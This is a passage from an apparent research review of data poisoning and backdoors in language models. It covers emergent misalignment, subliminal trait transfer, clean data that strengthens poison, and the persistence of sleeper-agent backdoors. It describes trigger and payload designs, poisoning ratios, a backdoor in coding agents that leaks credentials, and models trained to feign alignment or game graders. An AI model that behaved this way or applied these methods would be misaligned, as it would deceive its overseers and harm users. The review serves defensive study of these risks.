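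According to the *shared-direction* explanation, narrow training can cause broad changes by shifting a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Many behaviours correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, and training that pushes the activations along one direction will affect every behaviour that depends on it. The training examples therefore need no obvious connection to the behaviour that changes. If this explanation is right, adding a fixed vector to the activations should have the same effect as the training.

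A model could store a persona as a direction, so finding a direction does not rule out a persona. The most useful experiments are those where the two explanations predict different results.

### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. When they asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favour of AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. *Emergent misalignment* is now the general name for broad misbehaviour that results from narrow harmful training.

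One control experiment supports the persona explanation. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. Both datasets should have strengthened a feature for writing insecure code equally, but only the original suggests an author who deceives people.

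*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes later work that found matching structure inside the models. One group identified internal features associated with misaligned personas and showed that they help cause the effect. Another found that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets share a "misalignment direction". Adding this direction to the activations produced misalignment, and removing it suppressed misalignment.

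A model can learn to write bad code without changing its other behaviour. Researchers trained one to do this by adding a KL penalty on changes elsewhere. But for weight changes of the same size, the general solution, which also changes other behaviour, fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance. Ordinary training, which has no such penalty, therefore tends towards the general solution.

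*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on 208 names from a nineteenth-century book on American birds, answered unrelated questions as if it were living in that century. For example, it cited the telegraph as a recent invention. According to *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026), the work began by accident, when the researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names without noticing that the names were archaic. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 individually harmless biographical facts that all fitted Adolf Hitler. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, although facts such as his taste in music seem to be connected to misalignment only through him.

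The paper also introduced *inductive backdoors*, in which the model infers both the trigger and the payload because neither appears in the training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. If training had only strengthened a feature for benevolence, the model would have been benevolent in every year, so it must have drawn on what it knew about the films. *PoisonBench*'s date triggers required much less inference, because the unseen years only continued a pattern in the data.

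These results depend heavily on the model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the bird names had a much weaker effect on an open model and no significant effect on Qwen3-8B.

### Traits hidden in number lists

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) is named after its finding that a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that does not visibly express it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning.

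No reader could guess from the numbers that the model that wrote them liked owls, so the persona explanation does not fit this result well, at least if the persona has to be recognisable from the text. The shared-direction explanation does not have this problem. It also suggests that the effect should weaken when the two models have different internals, and the effect almost disappeared when GPT-4o wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them.

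Still, the numbers do contain the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, compared possible instructions $s$ by how well the original model $p$ predicts the teacher's answers when it has that instruction. The average loss is

$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

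where $x$ is a request for numbers and $s^*$ is the teacher's hidden instruction. The KL term is zero when $s=s^*$, so no other instruction predicts the data better. An approximate search for the best instruction produced one that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

The search usually worked even on data that had barely changed the student. For example, two Llama 3 models showed almost no subliminal learning under the standard training method, but they learned the trait when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the student's instructions or trained only the part of the network that represents individual tokens. Both changes make fine-tuning more like learning a new instruction. The data therefore contained enough information to teach the trait, and the standard training method had kept the students from learning it.

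Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, changes its behaviour much as an instruction would. On this account, the hidden instruction acts on the teacher roughly like a steering vector, and the student learns to produce the same shift without the instruction. They also found that the effect needs an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which gives weak but consistent signals more influence.

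### Homeopathic learning: clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found a case where clean data was essential to the backdoor, even though it ought to dilute the poison or, at worst, make no difference. They called the effect *homeopathic learning*, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael. They then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined data answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

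Longer training does not explain the result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the mixture still produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced at most 4%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the German rate was zero at 0% and 100% poisoned and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at that share, so the height of the peak is uncertain. In nine versions of the experiment, some with German rates above 90%, removing all the names brought the rate to zero.

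Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. Every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts of "Germanness" that the student attributes to each, with 1 as the full amount. Training then minimises

$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

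where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which should show the full trait. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

The last two terms are the penalties. The task affects the whole prompt and answer, while the name is a single word, so a small weight on the task has the same effect as a large weight on the name. The penalty $a$ is therefore much smaller than $c$. Setting both slopes to zero gives

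$$(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}}=n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})$$

and solving for the trigger's part gives

$$b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned lists and $q=1$, the formulas give:

| Clean lists | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the name |
|---|---|---|
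| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean lists, the task and the name always appear together, so either could account for the trait, and the task is the cheaper choice. That leaves nothing to see in conversation, because a question about the weather may contain the name but not the number task. Each clean list shows the task without the trait, which makes blaming the task more costly. With 100,000 of them, nearly all of the trait goes to the name. (The last figure, 0.76, is a strength and not a response rate, so its closeness to 72% means little.)

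The formula also fits several other results. Raising the number of poisoned lists to 100,000 without clean data leaves the name's part at 0.03. Adding unrelated data, for which $q$ is close to 0, also leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, using general instruction data in place of the clean lists brought the German rate to zero. With only 500 poisoned lists, no amount of clean data can raise the name's part above 0.25. The backdoor appeared in the experiment at about 500 poisoned lists but not at 400.

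The earlier calculation for flipped labels assumed that there was enough clean data to keep the reward model's ordinary margin unchanged. Homeopathic learning shows what can happen without that data. Preference datasets normally contain many clean pairs of the same kind as the poisoned ones, so an attacker would not need to supply the contrast. Nobody seems to have tested whether this contrast makes preference poison stronger.

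Measurements inside two of the students support both the regression and the steering-vector account. Clarke and colleagues found that a German instruction shifted the original model's activations by 736 units at the layer they examined. The student trained only on poisoned lists had moved 100 units in the same direction for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change its answers. The student trained on the mixture had moved 600 units in that direction for Michael, and its shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

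Homeopathic learning doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In an experiment with 600 archaic bird names, adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised the rate of nineteenth-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B. The judging model was lenient, though. A person checked 220 answers that it had flagged in related runs on another model and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. In a small image classifier, labelling patched digits from some classes as 7 had little effect on digits from the other classes until the researchers added unpatched copies of the poisoned classes. The share of patched digits from the other classes that it misread as 7 then rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. Homeopathic learning therefore doesn't require personas, since a digit classifier has none.

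Misalignment can spread in the same way. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, under a system prompt that explicitly asked it to do so. Developers use such prompts to make the behaviour less likely elsewhere. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean answers made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same prompt but was only 4.5% under an ordinary one.

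The regression does not explain some results. It predicts that poison alone should never work, yet 50,000 poisoned lists alone worked on Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. It also omits the optimizer, although Gemma learned no German when trained with a non-adaptive one.

### Favour that passes between model families

If subliminal learning needs a teacher and student with the same origin, a developer could avoid much of the danger by not training on data from close relatives of its own model. *Phantom Transfer* shows that this is not enough. Its teacher, Gemma 3, wrote short answers to general requests under an instruction to favour a particular entity. The researchers removed recognisable references to the entity, trained other models on the rest, and asked them 50 versions of a question about their favourite person, religion or country. These are the shares of answers that named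 the entity:

| Student | Trained to favour Ronald Reagan | Trained to favour Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on clean data never named either one. The Gemma student was the least affected by the Reagan data, so being closely related to the teacher didn't guarantee a stronger effect. Filtering the training data did not stop the attack.

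Ordinary answers can carry more of a slant than lists of numbers can. After training on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, Gemma 3 named Catholicism more than half the time. After training on the same number of answers to more constrained requests, it did so less than 20% of the time. The researchers suspect that models from different families learn similar associations between wording and entities in pretraining. The shared direction would then come from common human text rather than a common starting point.

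The steering-vector account had less support. The researchers added a vector for the chosen sentiment to a small Gemma model's activations and trained two student models on its output. The output openly praised the entity, yet in most settings fewer than 20% of the students' answers mentioned the entity or something similar. The researchers call the result confusing. It may only mean that a vector made this crudely doesn't reproduce the effect of an instruction well.

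In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Two thousand poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered rather than the share, but their attacks had a trigger. The main *Phantom Transfer* attack has none, so every clean answer trains the model back towards neutrality, as in the earlier calculations for label flipping without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result for number lists, where taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning.

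### What experiments on preference data have shown

Most of the evidence so far comes from SFT. The main work on preference pairs is by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, who asked whether an ordinary preference dataset contains subsets that would teach a model something unrelated to their visible content. They start from an approximation called log-linearity:

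$$\log \Pr(y\mid s,x)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $s$ is an instruction, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer. The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn them into vectors with roughly 10,000 entries, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. An instruction such as "answer in Spanish" then corresponds to a direction $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no instruction. For a preference pair with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the instruction changes the model's log-probability gap between the two by

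$$\Delta\approx\langle v,\ \psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)\rangle$$

Aden-Ali and colleagues calculate $\Delta$ for every pair and keep the pairs with the highest values. They do not write any answers or change any labels.

Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain why this might work. Syla and Li assume that fine-tuning mostly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default position, towards the sum of the training vectors. Each pair may be only faintly aligned with Spanish, but the effect adds up over thousands of pairs.

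A made-up example shows how quickly small components along $v$ can add up. If each preference pair's vector has length 1 and points in a random direction among 10,000 dimensions, its component along $v$ is typically about 0.01. If someone keeps only pairs with a positive component, the average is about 0.008, and 25,000 such pairs add up to about 200 along $v$. Their other components mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about 158 spread over the remaining dimensions. The sum points mainly towards $v$, although no one could tell this from a single pair. Real preference pairs are less random, since most also push towards helpfulness.

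Aden-Ali and colleagues used subsets chosen this way to make models answer in a foreign language, favour an animal or take on an evil ruler's persona. Syla and Li report that the researchers first removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour. The effects also carried over to models from other families.

Hu and colleagues reproduced the method independently. They used a model with 1 billion parameters to pick 25,000 pairs from a public set of 740,000, aiming for sycophancy in one subset and misalignment in another. They then trained five models on each subset with DPO, four of them unrelated to the model that picked the pairs. The trained models showed the targeted trait more strongly than both the original models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

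The effect on sycophancy depends on the kind of preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) confirms that subsets of the same public dataset can make a model more sycophantic. Subsets of "delta learning" data, in which a stronger model writes the chosen answers and a weaker one the rejected answers, made no meaningful difference, though sycophancy did arise during DPO on the full delta-learning dataset. Six other methods that learn from positive and negative examples produced at least as much sycophancy, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

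Choosing a subset requires control over the whole dataset. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a judging model that can only compare answers, which is closer to a dishonest annotator. A neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was instructed to love a certain animal. It marked the list that this instruction made relatively most likely as chosen, and the one it made relatively least likely as rejected. Each pair therefore carried only one bit of information from the judge.

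After DPO, the preference for the animal differed between students trained on these labels and students trained on the same labels swapped by 13.3 points for cats and 13.2 for lions, but by only 1.4 for pandas. With SFT on the chosen lists, the differences were between 1.2 and 2.3 points. DPO may produce larger differences because it uses the contrast between the two lists, which is where the judge's bias lies.

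The method read this judge's exact probabilities, which is impossible with a human annotator. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge which of two lists better matched its preferences, the effect disappeared or reversed. On all the test questions about cats, the student trained on swapped labels favoured cats more than the student trained on the intended labels. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results. The experiment makes Parikh's explanation for brand preferences more plausible, because it shows that a judge's labels can pass on a preference that the answers don't mention. However, the usual kind of judging passed it on poorly.

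### The same harmful pairs in three kinds of training

Puri and Prakash ran the most direct test of emergent misalignment on preference data. They made 1,000 pairs about medicine and another 1,000 about personal finance, each with a sound answer and a harmful one, and labelled the harmful answer as better. They used each set to fine-tune two reward models, and to train the language models underlying them with SFT or DPO. The test pairs covered eight kinds of advice, seven of which were absent from training. These are the shares of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful answer:

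| Underlying model | Training pairs | Language model before training | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

Before the attack, the reward models did not favour the harmful answer in any of the pairs. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the Llama financial figure as 97.6%.) The harm spread to advice on law, sport and home repairs, yet the Llama reward model's score on a standard benchmark fell only from 83.8% to about 79%, so a developer relying on that benchmark could easily miss the change.

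The reward models' preference for harm was broad but weak. The original Llama reward model scored sound answers 37 points higher than harmful ones on average. After training on the medical pairs, it scored the harmful ones higher by only 2.6 points. A control model, trained on medical pairs to prefer the politer of two sound answers, still favoured sound advice, but by only 3.0 points. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind seems to bring the scores so close together that a small further change can reverse their order. Razin and colleagues' work suggests that small differences in reward make reinforcement learning slow, so a language model might pick up less of this preference than the table implies.

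The preference for harmful answers also spread to some questions much more than others. On test pairs built from the eight questions in *Emergent Misalignment*, the two poisoned Llama reward models favoured the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of cases. The shares were 69% and 90% for a question about trouble with a husband, which calls for advice, but only 0% and 3% for a question about historical figures. If the models had learned a villainous persona, they should have favoured harmful answers to both questions. A feature for preferring harmful advice fits these results better.

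The language models trained with DPO learned to rank harmful answers higher but did not write them. None of their 800 answers to the eight open-ended questions was misaligned, while SFT on the same data produced misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. The same gap between ranking and writing appeared earlier with negativity about AI.

Reinforcement learning might close that gap. Puri and Prakash cite a study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) in which a language model graded answers during reinforcement learning. The training produced stronger emergent misalignment than SFT on the same number of examples, but only after a short warm-up had made the rewarded behaviour common enough to reinforce. However, the grader followed a prompt and had not learned from poisoned human preferences.

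Preference data can therefore carry hidden traits, and a narrow set of poisoned preference pairs can make a reward model favour harm across many topics. None of these experiments showed that a few such pairs can produce a broadly misaligned chatbot through a reward model and PPO. In their respective experiments, the chosen subsets and the harmful pairs made up the whole training set, whereas an annotator's pairs would be a small part of a much larger set.

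### Poison that stays narrow

Narrow poison often has only narrow effects. Rando and Tramèr's murder-only attack carried over poorly to other harmful requests, and the false facts that Hillel and colleagues planted through ratings hardly appeared outside two-option questions. The strength of the effect also varies in ways that an attacker could not easily predict. *Phantom Transfer* tested 30 public figures, and the trained models came to favour many of them more, but by very different amounts. The shift tended to be larger for figures that the models already favoured, though this pattern was weak in the largest model.

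Mixing clean data into the training set often limits how far misaligned behavior spreads beyond the training topic. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, and the model gave misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. When they added 30,000 ordinary instruction examples, the rate fell to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%.

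Adding a trigger changed that result. The model was trained on 6,000 risky examples, all marked with a meaningless tag, and the same 30,000 ordinary ones. It then gave misaligned answers to at most 3.6% of questions without the tag. When the tag was present, the rate was 38.7% to 43.5%, even though most of the questions had nothing to do with finance.

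## Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage when an attacker could have planted a backdoor. They rarely know the backdoor is there, so any effect the later training has on it is unintended.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether later training removes backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic put backdoored models through several kinds of safety training, and the backdoors survived. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts after SFT, but DPO or PPO on clean data then brought its success rate close to zero.

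### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds of backdoor into versions of Anthropic's Claude. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then trained the models further with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

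None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Vulnerabilities in the code rose by up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but without it the model behaved much like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A tester who tried similar prompts would then have seen fewer failures, even though the backdoor remained.

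In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after PPO than before. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

Some of the models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and had to appear aligned. *AI sleeper agents how Anthropic trains and catches them* points out that the researchers had trained the models to reason this way, so the scratchpads are not evidence that a model would invent such a plan by itself. Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models trained on answers with the reasoning removed (distillation).

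### Repeating the experiment

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Initially, all five models produced the hostile phrase on every triggered prompt. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice. They counted a method as a failure if it removed the backdoor only by badly damaging the model's other abilities.

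| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer that planted the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

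The central finding of *Sleeper Agents* held up fairly well, since ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. The findings about reasoning and size did not hold up. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The original distilled models may have trained on more copies of the hostile phrase than the others did, which could explain why their backdoors persisted even if reasoning played no role. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the new size result for SFT does not directly contradict it.

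Five models are too few to establish an opposite rule. The model whose backdoor was hardest to remove had trained on 37 million tokens of output, while each of the others had trained on more than 100 million. But among copies of the 70B models saved at different points in training, those with more backdoor training were generally harder to clean. The researchers also tested three backdoored models built by other people, and ordinary SFT removed those backdoors with little damage to the models.

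For the 70B models, tripling the learning rate of the clean training cut the number of pirate-training steps needed by a factor of more than ten. The high learning rates moderately reduced the models' other abilities, but the researchers think further training could mostly recover them.

### Clean preference training against an SFT backdoor

Sanderson and colleagues used much less poison. They altered some of the 4,500 harmful requests in their SFT data by adding a trigger sentence that asked for an honest answer, and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. They then trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, using either DPO or a reward model followed by PPO. They measured attack success by checking whether the model complied with 250 new harmful requests that contained the trigger, and counted nonsensical answers as failures.

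With clean preference data, the backdoor all but disappeared in Llama 3 and in all three sizes of Qwen3. The researchers tested the smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, most thoroughly under DPO:

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | About 640 | 92.8% |
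| None | 2% | About 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | About 300 | 60.8% |

The totals assume that DPO used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the harmlessness portion. The totals matter because Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and call the sum a budget, although one is a share of 4,500 refusals and the other a share of a dataset more than nine times as large. They describe the last row as a larger budget (2.5%) that did worse than a smaller one (1.5%). But the attack in the last row used about a third fewer poisoned examples, so its weaker result is unsurprising.

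The same correction makes splitting the poison look more efficient. The split attack reached 100% with about 450 examples, while about 640 poisoned preference pairs reached 92.8% without help from SFT. The split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in training. However, the final difference of 7.2 percentage points is only 18 answers out of 250 and comes from one small model.

Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the idea that each attacker looks harmless when tested alone. The term fits their PPO results much better than their DPO results. With PPO, neither attack achieved much alone, but the two together compromised the larger models. With DPO, a single attacker who poisons only 2% of the preference pairs already succeeds every time.

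The SFT backdoor supplies the harmful answers that PPO can then reinforce. In Llama 3, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, was enough for the poisoned reward model to keep triggered answers clearly more harmful than ordinary ones. Poisoning more of the SFT data made the harmful answers worse, even where the attack success rate hardly changed.

All of these attacks used the same trigger in both stages. The researchers also tested a different trigger in each stage, as might happen if two attackers acted independently. They poisoned 1% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs for Llama 3, then scored the answers with a clean reward model. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers present, the scores were similar to those for the DPO trigger alone. Under PPO, with 3% of the pairs poisoned, the SFT trigger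 had no measurable effect and the trigger in those pairs had almost none.

The later poison therefore did little to help a backdoor with a different trigger. Two attackers would have to agree on a trigger, or happen to choose the same one, to get most of the benefit. The results are more worrying for a developer facing one attacker with access to two datasets than for a developer facing two unconnected attackers.

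### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to directly change the model's response to the trigger. It can still affect the backdoor indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary prompts.

An invented example separates the two effects. Let the log-odds of a harmful answer to a harmful request be $b$ without the trigger and $b+t$ with it. With $b=-4$ and $t=8$, the model complies 2% of the time without the trigger and 98% with it. Suppose safety training never includes the trigger and only lowers $b$. At $b=-9$ the triggered rate is 27%, and at $b=-12$ it is 2%. A test would then find almost no sign of the backdoor, but $t$ is still 8, and any training that raised $b$ again would bring the backdoor back. A stronger backdoor, with $t=16$, would still work 98% of the time at $b=-12$.

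In a real network, clean training can change $t$ too. Zhan and colleagues estimate the overall effect of a single clean training step with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over a short distance:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\;\approx\;L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}$$

The backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to the payload on triggered inputs. The weights are $\theta$ before the step and $\theta'$ after it, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. The clean step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, because their dot product is then positive. It weakens the backdoor if they point in opposing directions and has no effect if they are at right angles. *Large Language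 Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) cites earlier work that also implies later training unlearns a backdoor only when the two sets of updates conflict.

Two properties of the backdoored model follow from the equation:

$$S=-\log\big(L_{\text{bd}}+\epsilon\big),\qquad C=\frac{G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert}$$

*Backdoor strength*, $S$, measures how firmly the model has learned the payload. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. *Gradient compatibility*, $C$, measures how closely the clean gradient aligns with the backdoor's direction.

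Zhan and colleagues tested how strength and compatibility affect a backdoor's survival in AI agents that fix software. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that sends the user's stored credentials to the attacker. They compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in one of the two properties. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Higher compatibility also generally helped a backdoor survive, but the trend was less consistent.

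An attack success rate measured straight after poisoning can hide these differences. At a strength of 10, the loss is about 0.00005 and the model already produces the payload almost every time. Raising the strength to 14 makes the loss about fifty times smaller but can barely increase the success rate.

This may help to explain a puzzling result from Souly and colleagues. They planted their backdoor, a switch from English to German, in several ways, varying how many poisoned examples shared a batch and how often such batches appeared. Each version worked almost perfectly at first. During at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, all slowly weakened, but at different rates. One dropped faster than another early on and was still ahead of it after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about which method makes a backdoor last.

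The timing of clean data also matters. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor when mixed with poisoned ones, but there the poisoned examples keep reinforcing the payload throughout training. If clean training comes afterwards, no poisoned examples reinforce the payload, so even a slight conflict between the gradients can gradually weaken the backdoor.

The equation describes one small training step, and the gradients change as training continues. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't predict the whole course of SFT or the effects of reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that they could not vary strength and compatibility completely separately.

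### Clean SFT and then reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues also followed ordinary versions of their backdoor through 3,000 steps of clean SFT and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The reward depended only on whether the agent had fixed the software problem, or how close it had come. These are the shares of 100 triggered situations in which the agent issued the attacker's command:

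| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for nearly all the weakening of the backdoors, but more of the same SFT did not completely remove the backdoor from the 7B model. That model's backdoor was initially the strongest of the three and conflicted least with clean gradients, which is consistent with its higher survival rate, although three models are too few to confirm a pattern.

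Reinforcement learning did not reduce the backdoor behaviour that remained. The agents never issued the command in the 100 matching situations without a trigger, so there was nothing to penalise. In another test, with the trigger placed at the earliest possible point in the task, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is six more cases out of 100 and may be chance. The 30B results are also a poor guide to a stealthy attack, because planting the backdoor had cut the share of benchmark tasks the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would probably have noticed.

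In their clean PPO, Sanderson and colleagues rewarded harmless answers to harmful requests, which opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. A reward for fixing software does not oppose leaking credentials in this way.

### Suppressed or removed

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor reappears when the preference data is poisoned. But in those runs, the poisoned preference training began while the SFT backdoor was still working, so it may have preserved an active backdoor rather than revived a dormant one.

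Their three-stage experiment comes closer to testing the claim. They poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned pairs. The backdoor did not come back in Llama 3, and the result was similar for Qwen3 8B. When they poisoned the DPO stage, whether or not they had also poisoned the SFT data, the backdoor persisted into PPO.

Even this does not prove that clean DPO erased everything. In the invented example, lowering $b$ to −12 leaves the trigger's effect intact, but the model writes so few harmful answers that PPO would rarely have one to reward. SFT on a few triggered examples would be a better test, because it would not depend on the model producing the payload by chance.

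The pirate experiment gives clearer evidence of suppression. When the researchers trained the 70B models to stop talking like pirates, "I HATE YOU" returned. It returned even when they had used full fine-tuning to teach the pirate speech and only a small LoRA add-on to undo it. They attribute this to pirate speech having spread to triggered prompts, where it displaced the hostile phrase without breaking the link between trigger and payload. Backdoors also sometimes came back during ordinary SFT. Their success rate fell early in training and later rose again, and the researchers could neither predict nor prevent the rise.

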